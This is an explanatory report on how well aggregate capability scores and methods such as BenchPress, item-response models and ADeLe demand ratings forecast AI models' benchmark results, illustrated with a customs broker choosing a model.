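Evidence from current benchmarks supports part of Spearman's view. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among capability benchmarks, model rankings often agreed as closely between tests of different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between tests of the same concept. This suggests a benchmark's subject label matters less than its creators might expect.

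Benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Some of the agreement across subjects may therefore come from shared formats, which a real job may not use. Desai and colleagues excluded tasks that needed human marking or more than one exchange with the model, so their results don't show whether the rankings would hold for negotiation or for a customs query that takes several rounds of correspondence.

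## Predicting a model's missing scores from its known ones

Forecasts are most accurate when the only missing score is one model's result on a benchmark that many other models have already been tested on. The analyst can estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from those models' scores, which leaves only the new model's capability to estimate. Such forecasts are useful to developers, who run the same benchmarks repeatedly while building a model, because evaluations can take days and cost thousands of dollars. The customs broker has no scores on declarations from any model, and so should expect errors at least as large as those in this easy case.

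### How BenchPress fills an empty cell

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a forecasting method called BenchPress on a score matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, as it stood in May 2026. They collected the scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%, contain a score. BenchPress forecasts the rest in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to its log-odds, ln(s ÷ (100 − s)). This logit transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.
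2. Standardise each benchmark, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Forecast each missing value as overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + correction.
4. Undo the standardisation and the logit transform to get back to a percentage.

The model offset is the distance of a model's known scores from the overall average, so it plays the part of an aggregate score. The benchmark offset has little left to do, because standardising has already set each benchmark's average to zero. The correction allows for models that do better on some kinds of benchmark than on others. Each model gets two numbers, u₁ and u₂, each benchmark gets two of its own, v₁ and v₂, and

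correction = u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂

A table of corrections with this form has rank 2. To find the numbers, the program solves for the models' values while holding the benchmarks' values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values settle. A penalty on large values limits overfitting to noise.

Suppose models average 0.5 in log-odds (about 62%) on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a new model's known scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Without a correction, the forecast is 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.46 in log-odds, or 81%. If the model's two numbers are 1 and −0.5 and the benchmark's are 0.6 and 0.4, the correction is 1 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.4, which raises the forecast to 1.94, or 87%.

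Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because errors on held-out scores were smallest at that rank and grew at higher ones. In the completed table, one dimension tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search, and doesn't order models by strength.

They also report that two dimensions explain over 90% of the variance in blocks of the table with no empty cells. But these blocks are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks and only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five dimensions. In a pool of 118 models and 114 benchmarks, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* needed eight dimensions to reach 90%. Such a sparse table may have too little data to identify more than two dimensions, even if models differ in more.

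### How large the errors are

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the data. The median absolute error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 for guessing a benchmark's average for every model. A forecast that used only each model's average standing, without the logit transform, had an error of 8.2 points.

The result held up on other data. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On scores from HELM, a public collection of evaluations, it was 2.9 points. BenchPress added less there, because guessing each benchmark's median score gave an error of only 4.1 points.

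The researchers also had GPT-5.5 forecast the hidden scores, using results from five similar models. When it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, its median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's. With the names hidden, its error rose to 4.7 points. GPT-5.5 may therefore have used memorized information about particular models, perhaps including the scores it was forecasting.

BenchPress also predicts the order of models well when their scores are far apart. It put 83.8% of all pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. These percentages are medians across benchmarks, so they give only a rough estimate for closer pairs, but they imply that it got about 56% of those right, where guessing would get 50%. The forecasts are therefore of little help with the close pairs that matter most to a buyer.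 Some of these comparisons were between a forecast and a real score, because a pair counted if at least one of its two scores was a forecast.

A developer who can afford to run only a few benchmarks might use those scores to forecast the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best five to run and chose GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Forecasts from these five had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set of five.

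Both figures make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they then measured the error, and they say that the results don't show how well a fixed set of five would transfer. They also counted the scores on those five benchmarks as forecasts with zero error. Those scores could make up as much as 16% of the total. If they make up 16%, the median error of 3.93 across all scores is only about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to forecast.

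Medians also hide the worst forecasts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them because a few large misses would dominate a mean, but a buyer relying on a single forecast may care most about those misses. The typical error was about 40 times as large for some models as for others. A companion program can flag many doubtful cases by checking how much several forecasting methods disagree and how much related data the table contains. The median error was 1.8 points among the fifth of forecasts it marked safest.

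The test excludes rarely run benchmarks. The original collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of cells filled. The researchers merged near-duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This filter made a modest difference. The median error was 4.9 points without it and fell to 3.8 with stricter filters. A problem that is harder to fix is that nobody can check a forecast for an empty cell, and most of the scores available for checking come from popular models on popular benchmarks.

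### What makes the forecasts fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed various kinds of data before fitting BenchPress, to see which of them the forecasts depend on.

| Data removed | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the available scores on the target benchmark | Worse |
| Every benchmark correlating at 0.85 or more with the target | Worse |
| Every benchmark in the same category as the target | No detectable effect |
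| Every model correlating at 0.95 or more with the target model | Worse |
| Every other model from the same developer | No clear effect |

Forecasts were also worse for benchmarks on which models' scores varied widely, and for weak models.

The result for categories is encouraging for predicting scores on an unfamiliar subject. Predicting scores on a coding benchmark doesn't require other coding benchmarks in the table, provided that some benchmark, on any subject, produces similar gaps between the models' scores. This agrees with Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks on different subjects often rank models alike. However, the experiment covered only 43 benchmarks and could have missed a small effect.

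Removing close correlates made predictions worse, and a new task type has no known close correlates to begin with. Customs declarations might have a close match among existing benchmarks, perhaps one that involves extracting figures from tables, but the broker would have to compare models' scores on both tasks to find it, and there are no scores on declarations. Picking a benchmark that looks similar would be a poor substitute, since similarity of subject made no detectable difference in this experiment. A benchmark in the experiment also still had some of its own scores from other models after losing its closest correlates, while a new task type has none.

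The broker could change this by running about eight existing models, the minimum for the BenchPress table, on a trial set of past declarations. The declarations would then serve as another benchmark, and a newly released model's result on them would be a missing score to predict.

Eight models may still be too few to identify a reliable match. Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data to check, 127 correlate at 0.85 or more, positively or negatively, with at least one other. Some of these correlations involve only five models. With five models, two unrelated and normally distributed sets of scores correlate this strongly about 7% of the time, so a benchmark with a hundred possible partners would have around seven such matches by chance.

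In the table, scores on GDPval (professional work products) and WideSearch (web searches by AI agents) correlate at 0.99 across five models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against concluding that skill at one forecasts skill at the other. All five are leading models, and the strongest overall tends to score highest on both. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* describes an earlier version of the BenchPress table as "estimation-limited", meaning that too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate its correlations well.

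### Forecasting 112 tasks from 16 questions

BenchPress uses only whole-benchmark scores. Krumdick and colleagues used answers to individual questions, so they could forecast a model's results before it had finished one benchmark. They assembled a dataset called WILD, in which 65 models answer 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The tasks come from 27 benchmarks and include school mathematics, medical exams, coding and reading comprehension.

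Their formula gives the chance of success on a question as

success = σ(slope × (general ability + weighted sum of other abilities − difficulty))

Every question depends on the general ability and has its own weights for the other two abilities. The researchers fitted the slopes, weights and difficulties to the answers of 55 models, then estimated the abilities of the remaining ten from a small number of answers. They did this for 20 random splits of the models.

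The program picks questions one at a time, based on how a model has done so far. With only one ability, the most informative question for a given slope would be one the model had an even chance of answering correctly. With several abilities, the program picks the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty in its forecasts for the target tasks. The forecasts for 112 other tasks had a mean absolute error of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 points after 128 questions.

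Part of that error comes from the limited number of test questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked each forecast against 128 held-out questions, and a model with a true success rate of 50% will rarely get exactly 64 of them right. A forecaster who knew that rate, but nothing about the particular questions, would still be off by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

Estimating several abilities gave better forecasts than estimating one, but only with enough questions. After 16 questions, the two versions were about equally accurate overall, although the version with several abilities did better on mathematics and the version with one did better on SQuAD, a reading test. After 128 questions, the version with several abilities had the lower error on every task. A few answers can place a model on one scale, but detecting an unusual profile of abilities takes more. After 16 questions, the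 hardest model to forecast was Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist.

The 55 models used for fitting had already answered every question in all 163 tasks, so these results are not forecasts about unfamiliar tasks. The 16 new answers were needed only to place one more model among those 55. The program also used the known slopes and weights of the target questions to choose which 16 to ask. It couldn't select informative questions for a new task, such as customs declarations, without other models' answers on that task.

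WILD also consists mainly of short tasks with clear answers. Its main analysis excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a small trial with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks showed no significant loss of accuracy.

### When the new model is the strongest

Splitting the models at random makes forecasting easier than it would be for a new frontier model. Seventeen of the 65 models in WILD belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so a held-out model often had close relatives among the 55. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that forecasts from small samples of questions became much less accurate when the new model was better than those used for fitting. In that case, no existing method consistently beat the simple method of asking the model a random sample of questions and reporting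 the share it answered correctly.

This can happen in WILD, for example, when all 55 models fail a question. Their answers don't show how far the question is beyond their ability, so the program predicts that any new model will fail it too. Suppose all 55 models failed the same 20 of a task's 100 questions. The forecast for a new model could then never exceed 80%, even if the model scored 90% by answering the other 80 questions and half of those 20 correctly.

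This does not necessarily contradict Zeng and Papailiopoulos's finding that strong models are easier to forecast than weak ones, because their table contains several strong models of similar ability, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each helps to forecast the others. Removing a model's closest peers made forecasts of its scores worse, and including recent models improved forecasts for new ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress was not designed to forecast a much stronger model from weaker ones alone.

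*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses answers models have already given to forecast missing scores. It converts the text of each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compares models by their answers to similar, though not necessarily identical, questions. The method places models that answer alike close together on a map. It predicts a model's missing score by averaging the scores of the five nearest models that have been tested on the benchmark.

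They also ran a stricter test than hiding scores at random, excluding every model from the target model's developer. With about half the scores known, a low-rank method modelled on BenchPress had a mean error of 10.5 points on 18 HELM tasks and 9.6 points on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever, another public collection. Combining it with the new method reduced these errors to 10.0 and 6.9, although the improvement on HELM was not statistically significant. These errors are not directly comparable with BenchPress's 4.6, which is a median and comes from a different table. They suggest that a buyer should allow for errors of around 10 points when the data include no close relative of the new model.

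The new method helps most when data are scarce. With ten models in the HELM data, it reduced the mean error from 13.9 to 12.0 points. With a single question from each task, combining the map with the model's own result gave an error of 12.6 points, compared with 29.2 for the result alone. The map shows only which models resemble one another, so the method still needs other models' scores on the target benchmark. It cannot predict a model's score on customs declarations, for example, if none of the model's neighbours has attempted them.

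## Predicting a whole benchmark left out of the score

An aggregate capability score correlates with its component benchmarks partly because it contains them. Suppose twelve benchmarks are completely uncorrelated with one another. The average of the twelve still correlates with each one at 1 ÷ √12, or 0.29, whereas the average of any eleven correlates with the twelfth at 0, as it should. A leave-one-benchmark-out test therefore recalculates the score without the target benchmark before using it to forecast results on that benchmark.

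Factors need the same precaution. If the factor analysis includes the target benchmark, the target's scores influence the factors later used to predict them. A similar leak can occur if the analyst estimates the loadings using scores from the models on which the forecasts will be tested.

### One average against three factors

Zhu's test on economic benchmarks guards against both leaks. The scores come from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model under the same harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions during a test). For each of the four economic benchmarks, Zhu extracted three factors from the other eleven benchmarks, using only four-fifths of the 96 configurations, and fitted a formula to the same four-fifths to predict the benchmark score from the factors. Zhu then applied the factor weights and the formula to the remaining fifth.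 Zhu repeated the whole procedure until every configuration had a forecast, and tested several other predictors in the same way.

The errors below are root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared residual), in standard deviations of the target benchmark.

| Predictor | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
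| First of the three factors alone | 0.950 | 11% |
| All three factors | 0.433 | 81% |

A plain average provides most of the predictive accuracy. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, using three factors instead of the average would reduce the error from 9.5 points to 8.7. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs of models ranked in the right order would rise from about 84% to 86%.

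The gain is small but probably real. The difference in mean squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, and it was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The gain was no larger for economic benchmarks than for others. Three factors reduced the squared error by an average of 0.048 on the other eight benchmarks, which cover subjects such as physics, scientific coding and following instructions.

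The three factors are compared with the average score, which is a strong baseline. Zhu rotated the factors, a standard step that makes them easier to interpret but spreads general ability across all three, so the first rotated factor is a poor index by itself. If that factor had been the baseline, the gain from using three factors would have looked nearly twenty times as large.

Whether three factors help depends on the forecasting method. The rows for the average and for all three factors come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and penalises large weights. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs and forecast each group's mean result. With these, three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other. The reversal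 is probably due to a shortage of data, since 96 configurations are few for choosing cut-offs on three factors, and the tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the average as the only input. Still, using three factors instead of the average lost about five times as much accuracy with trees as it gained with ridge regression.

Zhu set four hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Result |
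|---|---|
| One factor accounts for most of the variance that the benchmarks share | Supported |
| That factor tracks release dates, and adjusting for dates cuts its share by at least 15 points | First half supported; the cut was 14.9 points |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Not supported |
| Several factors forecast economic benchmarks better than one index | Supported with linear methods |

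The last two results are compatible because the tests have different thresholds. A second dimension counted as a separate factor only if it stood out from what random data of the same size would produce, and it fell well short. Structure much weaker than that can still improve a forecast.

The advance planning deserves only modest weight. According to file records on Zhu's own system, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes, and Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards. The plan did not specify a forecasting method, although the result depended on the method. Its rule for choosing the number of factors would also have kept one instead of three. Zhu reports all of this, and a check in which ridge regression gains from any number of factors between two and five.

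A more serious limitation is that the table contained benchmarks closely related to the ones left out. The predictors for τ³-Banking included τ²-Bench, from the previous generation of the same family, in which a model uses tools while talking to a simulated customer. The predictors for Terminal-Bench v2.1 included Terminal-Bench Hard. Even withholding the whole economic group, which Zhu did not do, would have left Terminal-Bench Hard in the table, because Zhu classed it as scientific coding. The 77% is therefore probably too optimistic for a task like customs declarations, which has no known related benchmark in the table.

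### Why models years apart make benchmarks agree

Release timing and model size alone explain 46% of the variance in economic scores, about three-fifths of what the average of eleven benchmarks explains.

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate merely because models improve over time. Suppose models get better at both coding and reading images every year, and this trend accounts for 80% of the variance in scores on a benchmark for each skill, across models from several years. The other 20% comes from choices developers make separately for each skill. The two benchmarks then correlate at 0.8 across all the models, but at 0 among models released on the same day. Zhu points out that strong positive correlations fit this explanation as well as a single underlying capability.

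The mix of models tested on each benchmark can also distort comparisons between benchmarks. In *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, a first attempt to group benchmarks by their scores instead grouped them by release date, and so by which models had been tested on them. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives the example of Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, which covers only models released since December 2024. Benchmarks may rank some models differently when all of them were released so close together.

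Correlations also fall in a narrow group when the benchmarks really do depend on the same ability. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation between ability and a new task's scores across all models, and let u be the standard deviation of ability in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation across all models. The correlation in the narrower group is

restricted correlation = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

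To see why, put ability and task scores on scales with a standard deviation of 1. Ability contributes r² to the variance of the scores, and everything else contributes 1 − r². Narrowing the group reduces ability's contribution to u² × r² but leaves the rest as it was. If r is 0.9 and the spread of ability shrinks to 30%, the correlation is

0.27 ÷ √(0.19 + 0.0729) = 0.53

| Spread of ability, compared with all models | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
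|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 60% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 68% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 56% |

The last column again assumes a bell curve. The typical forecast error is 0.44 of the original standard deviation in every row, so forecasts of a model's score are as accurate in a narrow group as in a wide one. Forecasting the models' order is harder in a narrow group because their scores are closer together.

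The formula assumes a straight-line relation, errors of similar size at every ability level, and a group chosen on ability alone. Psychologists use it in hiring studies, where employers see job performance only for the applicants they hired. For AI models, it gives a rough idea of how much a correlation across several years of releases could overstate the correlation among models released in one season.

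### Taking out date and size

Range restriction and a shared trend both make agreement look weaker among models of the same age. If range restriction is the only cause, the aggregate score still measures an ability that matters for the new task, and a large enough gap in score between two models will predict which one does better on it. If benchmarks agree only because of a shared trend, even a large gap between two models released in the same month doesn't help predict which will do better on a task outside the score.

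To test how much of the general factor was only a shared trend over time, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, whereas it would have collapsed if the factor were only a trend. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice as large as the estimate. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the share fell by 24.1 points.

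This adjustment removes real progress as well as any coincidence of timing, because newer models have better data and training methods. It tests what the benchmarks measure among models of the same age, which is what a buyer usually needs to know.

Zhu adjusted only the factor analysis for dates, and the forecasts used unadjusted scores. Their accuracy among models of the same date and size can be estimated roughly. Date and size leave about 54% of the variance in economic scores unexplained, and the average of the other benchmarks leaves 23%. If the average forecasts equally well at every date, it explains 1 − 23 ÷ 54, or about 58%, of the variance among models of the same date and size. It would then put about 77% of pairs in the right order, compared with 84% for the whole set and 50% for guessing.

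Many of the models in Zhu's table have no published size. Kearns used open models, whose sizes are public, and so could adjust for size directly. The data cover 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks such as detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of code draws. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores to the logarithm of model size. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task.

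The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64 before the adjustment and 0.48 among the residuals, where a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations. Because three-quarters of the original correlation remained, a general factor in this table can't reflect only size. The adjustment didn't remove differences in release date or training data, which could explain some of the remaining correlation.

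The first factor's share of the variance changes so much with the choice of scale that it cannot settle how many numbers a forecast needs. Errors on left-out benchmarks are better evidence. In Kearns's data, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in a plain analysis and 41% in one that converted scores to log-odds and took account of size. Converting the scores without accounting for size also gave 41%, so the conversion seems to have caused the drop. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion raised the share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Zhu acknowledges choosing the 15-point threshold for the date adjustment after misreading Kearns's drop as an effect of size.

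### One number or several

Kearns also ran a leave-one-out test, and made it harder by fitting each forecast to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task and checking it on the highest 20%. Two of the methods summarised scores on the other 18 tasks in five numbers. The one that used principal components had a mean squared error of 1.47 in log-odds, and the one that used factors that took account of model size had an error of 1.16. Forecasts from size alone had an error of 3.56, so results on other tasks contain much information that size does not.

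The choice between components and factors mattered less. The difference between them was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task, working out when someone could have been somewhere. Both methods used five dimensions, so the test does not show whether five were better than one.

More dimensions let an analyst describe a new task in more detail, but the analyst must also estimate more values. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. To forecast scores on a left-out task, they ran 12 varied models on it, used the results to estimate how strongly the task depended on each factor, and forecast the other 48 models' scores. Forecasts and real scores correlated above 0.85 for tasks that resembled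 others in the set, such as reading-comprehension tests. Errors were larger for tasks with few similar tasks in the set, such as bAbI, a collection of short stories that test reasoning.

Twelve scores are few for estimating eight loadings. A forecast from a single index needs only a slope and an intercept, which the same twelve trial runs would estimate more precisely. Maimon and colleagues found that their factors did better than principal components, but they did not compare them with a plain average of scores on the other tasks.

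Their factors also worked less well on newer models. Maimon and colleagues estimated the factors from 48 earlier models and applied them to 12 newer ones. The mean squared error was 0.32 to 0.42 of the tasks' variance, compared with 0.10 for the earlier models. They consider this increase moderate and conclude that the factors are largely stable. For a buyer interested in the latest releases, an error three or four times as large is a considerable loss of accuracy.

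In one outside comparison, covering 13 models, the simple average of all task scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with users' preferences on LMArena, compared with 0.73 for the average of the eight factors. Thirteen models are too few to establish which average is better. Averaging the factors also discards detail that might have made them useful.

Measuring several abilities instead of one has a clearer advantage in forecasting which questions a given model will get right. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates a detailed ability profile for each of 41 models from one mathematics benchmark and uses it to forecast the model's answers on another. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the forecast gave the first a higher chance of success 77% to 86% of the time. Forecasts based on a single ability did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This is expected when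 the new questions' difficulties are unknown, because a model's single ability then gives the same forecast for every question. The experiment covered only mathematics, where a profile from one benchmark should fit another fairly well.

Profiles are less reliable for picking the best model at a particular skill. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) ranks 5,055 models on separate factors, using their answers to 858 questions. The rank intervals for the five highest-scoring models on each factor all include first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of places.

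A version of the ECI with four abilities instead of one has a similar shortage of data. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the cells in its table of scores are filled, and repeated fits gave different sets of abilities until the developers added assumptions, including that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. With those assumptions, the four-ability version forecast missing scores better than a one-ability version.

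Some of that improvement probably comes from the human test-takers in the table. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. The four abilities may help less among models alone. The test also left out single scores instead of whole benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about predicting a benchmark that the index has never included.

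### Choosing between models of the same month

Suppose the customs broker is choosing among several models released this month. The size of the gap between two of them matters more than which one is ahead. With the error that Zhu found for the plain average, and a benchmark on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance that the model with the higher forecast really does better is:

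| Gap between the two forecasts | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 56% |
| 5 points | 65% |
| 10 points | 77% |
| 20 points | 93% |

These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated between the two models. They also assume that performance on customs declarations depends on the aggregate score as strongly as performance on Zhu's economic benchmarks does, which nobody has checked. The broker could reasonably drop a model far behind the others, but should treat models within a few points of each other as tied.

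Comparing this month's model with one from two years ago is easier, but the aggregate score adds less to the prediction. The newer model would probably win on most tasks, and the broker could have guessed that from the release dates. Zhu therefore suggests comparing models within a single release window. Being right about many pairs of old and new models is little evidence that a forecaster can tell which of two new models to buy.

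Separate benchmark scores are worth checking when two models are tied overall, especially if one is a specialist. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may be very capable in its field despite a low ECI. However, extra factors improved Zhu's forecasts only slightly, even though Zhu could estimate their weights from dozens of configurations with scores on the target benchmark, data the broker lacks.

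Some forecasts are still far off even with three factors. Zhu's best forecasts of an economic benchmark were for GDPval, which tests professional work, and they explained 88% of the variance. Yet a version of Grok 4.3 without extended reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its forecast. An error that large would put a model with a middling forecast ahead of about 87% of the field. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that scored furthest below their forecasts. If any of the tied models would also score far from its forecast, probably only a trial on real declarations would reveal it.

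## Tasks that no model has attempted

An aggregate capability score still estimates each model's ability when no model has attempted a task, but there are no results to show how difficult the task is. Some researchers try to estimate the difficulty from the task itself. The first scores on newly invented tests are another kind of evidence, because they show how leading models perform on unfamiliar tasks.

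### Rating what a question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes ADeLe, a method that rates the demands of a question using 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, so a multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%.

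The levels are meant to be comparable across rubrics. About one person in 100 should be able to answer a level-3 question, and about one in 1,000 a level-4 question. Zhou and colleagues set these levels by rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to later work.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which were too many to rate by hand. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 of them. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

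Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the same questions. For each model and rubric, they took the questions whose level on that rubric was at least as high as on any other, and fitted a curve of success rate against level. A model's ability on a rubric is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities form its ability profile. For example, Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the questions used for natural science correctly, and its ability there is 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

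Neither the ratings nor the abilities depend on how other models performed, so an analyst can rate a question that no model has attempted, which the Epoch Capabilities Index cannot do.

### One question, step by step

One of the examples in the study is a logic puzzle. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing certain does.) The method deals with it in three steps:

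1. GPT-4o rates the puzzle on every rubric. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. Suppose that no other demand is above 2 and that unguessability is close to 100%, because there are no options to choose from.
2. An analyst compares the ratings with a model's profile. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3, so it should solve a level-4 puzzle slightly more often than not.
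3. A program called an assessor turns the 19 ratings into a chance of success, say 60%.

The assessor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each model has its own assessor, trained on that model's successes and failures on other questions. The assessor doesn't use the ability profile, which helps people understand why a model is likely to succeed or fail.

The ratings for length and unusualness matter because a question can be hard without requiring much ability. Suppose an exercise contains ten of these puzzles and gives credit only if all ten answers are right. The demand on logical reasoning is still 4, but a model that solves each puzzle 60% of the time, independently, would get credit only 0.6% of the time.

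Profiles can also explain why one model gets very different scores on benchmarks that are all meant to test reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rates 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning. The small DeepSeek model answers 90.5% of GSM8K correctly, but only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, where some demands reach 4 or 5. It scores slightly lower on GPQA's graduate science questions (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%), although GPQA requires less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires.

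### How well the ratings forecast success

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two that work from a question's text. One was the language model Llama, trained further to predict success. The other was a random forest that used a list of numbers representing the average meaning of the question's words. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the detailed results in an earlier version of the study.

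The first number in each cell below measures discrimination, the chance that the assessor gave a higher forecast to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between the forecast chance of success and the actual success rate. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward stronger models.

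| Questions being forecast | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than the trained Llama does, though they give more accurate probabilities. On new tasks they distinguish them better than Llama, and on new benchmarks their advantage is larger. The assessor based on word meanings does slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which topics and wordings were associated with success on the training benchmarks, and those patterns didn't hold elsewhere.

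The drop on new benchmarks is larger for reasoning models. Discrimination falls from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues point to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models, and to benchmarks whose demands barely overlap with those of the others. They expect a broader set of questions to restore the accuracy, but until someone shows that it does, the method is least reliable for reasoning models, which buyers are now most likely to consider.

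A forecast of a whole benchmark's score can be off by more than the calibration error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. If the assessor gives every question on two equally long benchmarks a 70% chance of being answered correctly, and the model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other, the forecast is perfectly calibrated across all the questions but off by 20 points on each benchmark.

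Each assessor predicts which questions a single model will get right, so these results also don't show whether the method can rank models. Zhou and colleagues accept that average accuracy can help somewhat in choosing between systems.

The new benchmarks also closely resembled the old ones. All consisted of written questions with checkable answers, because the researchers excluded tasks that required long answers or had several valid ones. They also dropped the roughly 12% of remaining questions on which two AI graders didn't agree with enough confidence. The customs broker could have GPT-4o rate past declarations without having any model attempt them, but a declaration that takes 50 steps and a search for missing papers is very different from any of the 63 tasks.

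Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy in forecasting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure seems to come from the forecasts' discrimination for GPT-4o, which is 0.882 on familiar tasks but 0.852 on new ones. Discrimination is also different from accuracy, which is the share of forecasts that turn out to be right.

### Forecasts from a written description

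A forecaster may have only a description of a planned test, with no questions to rate. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models can forecast scores from such descriptions. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, data, scoring and prompts, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. GPT-5 then used the description to forecast a score from 0 to 100.

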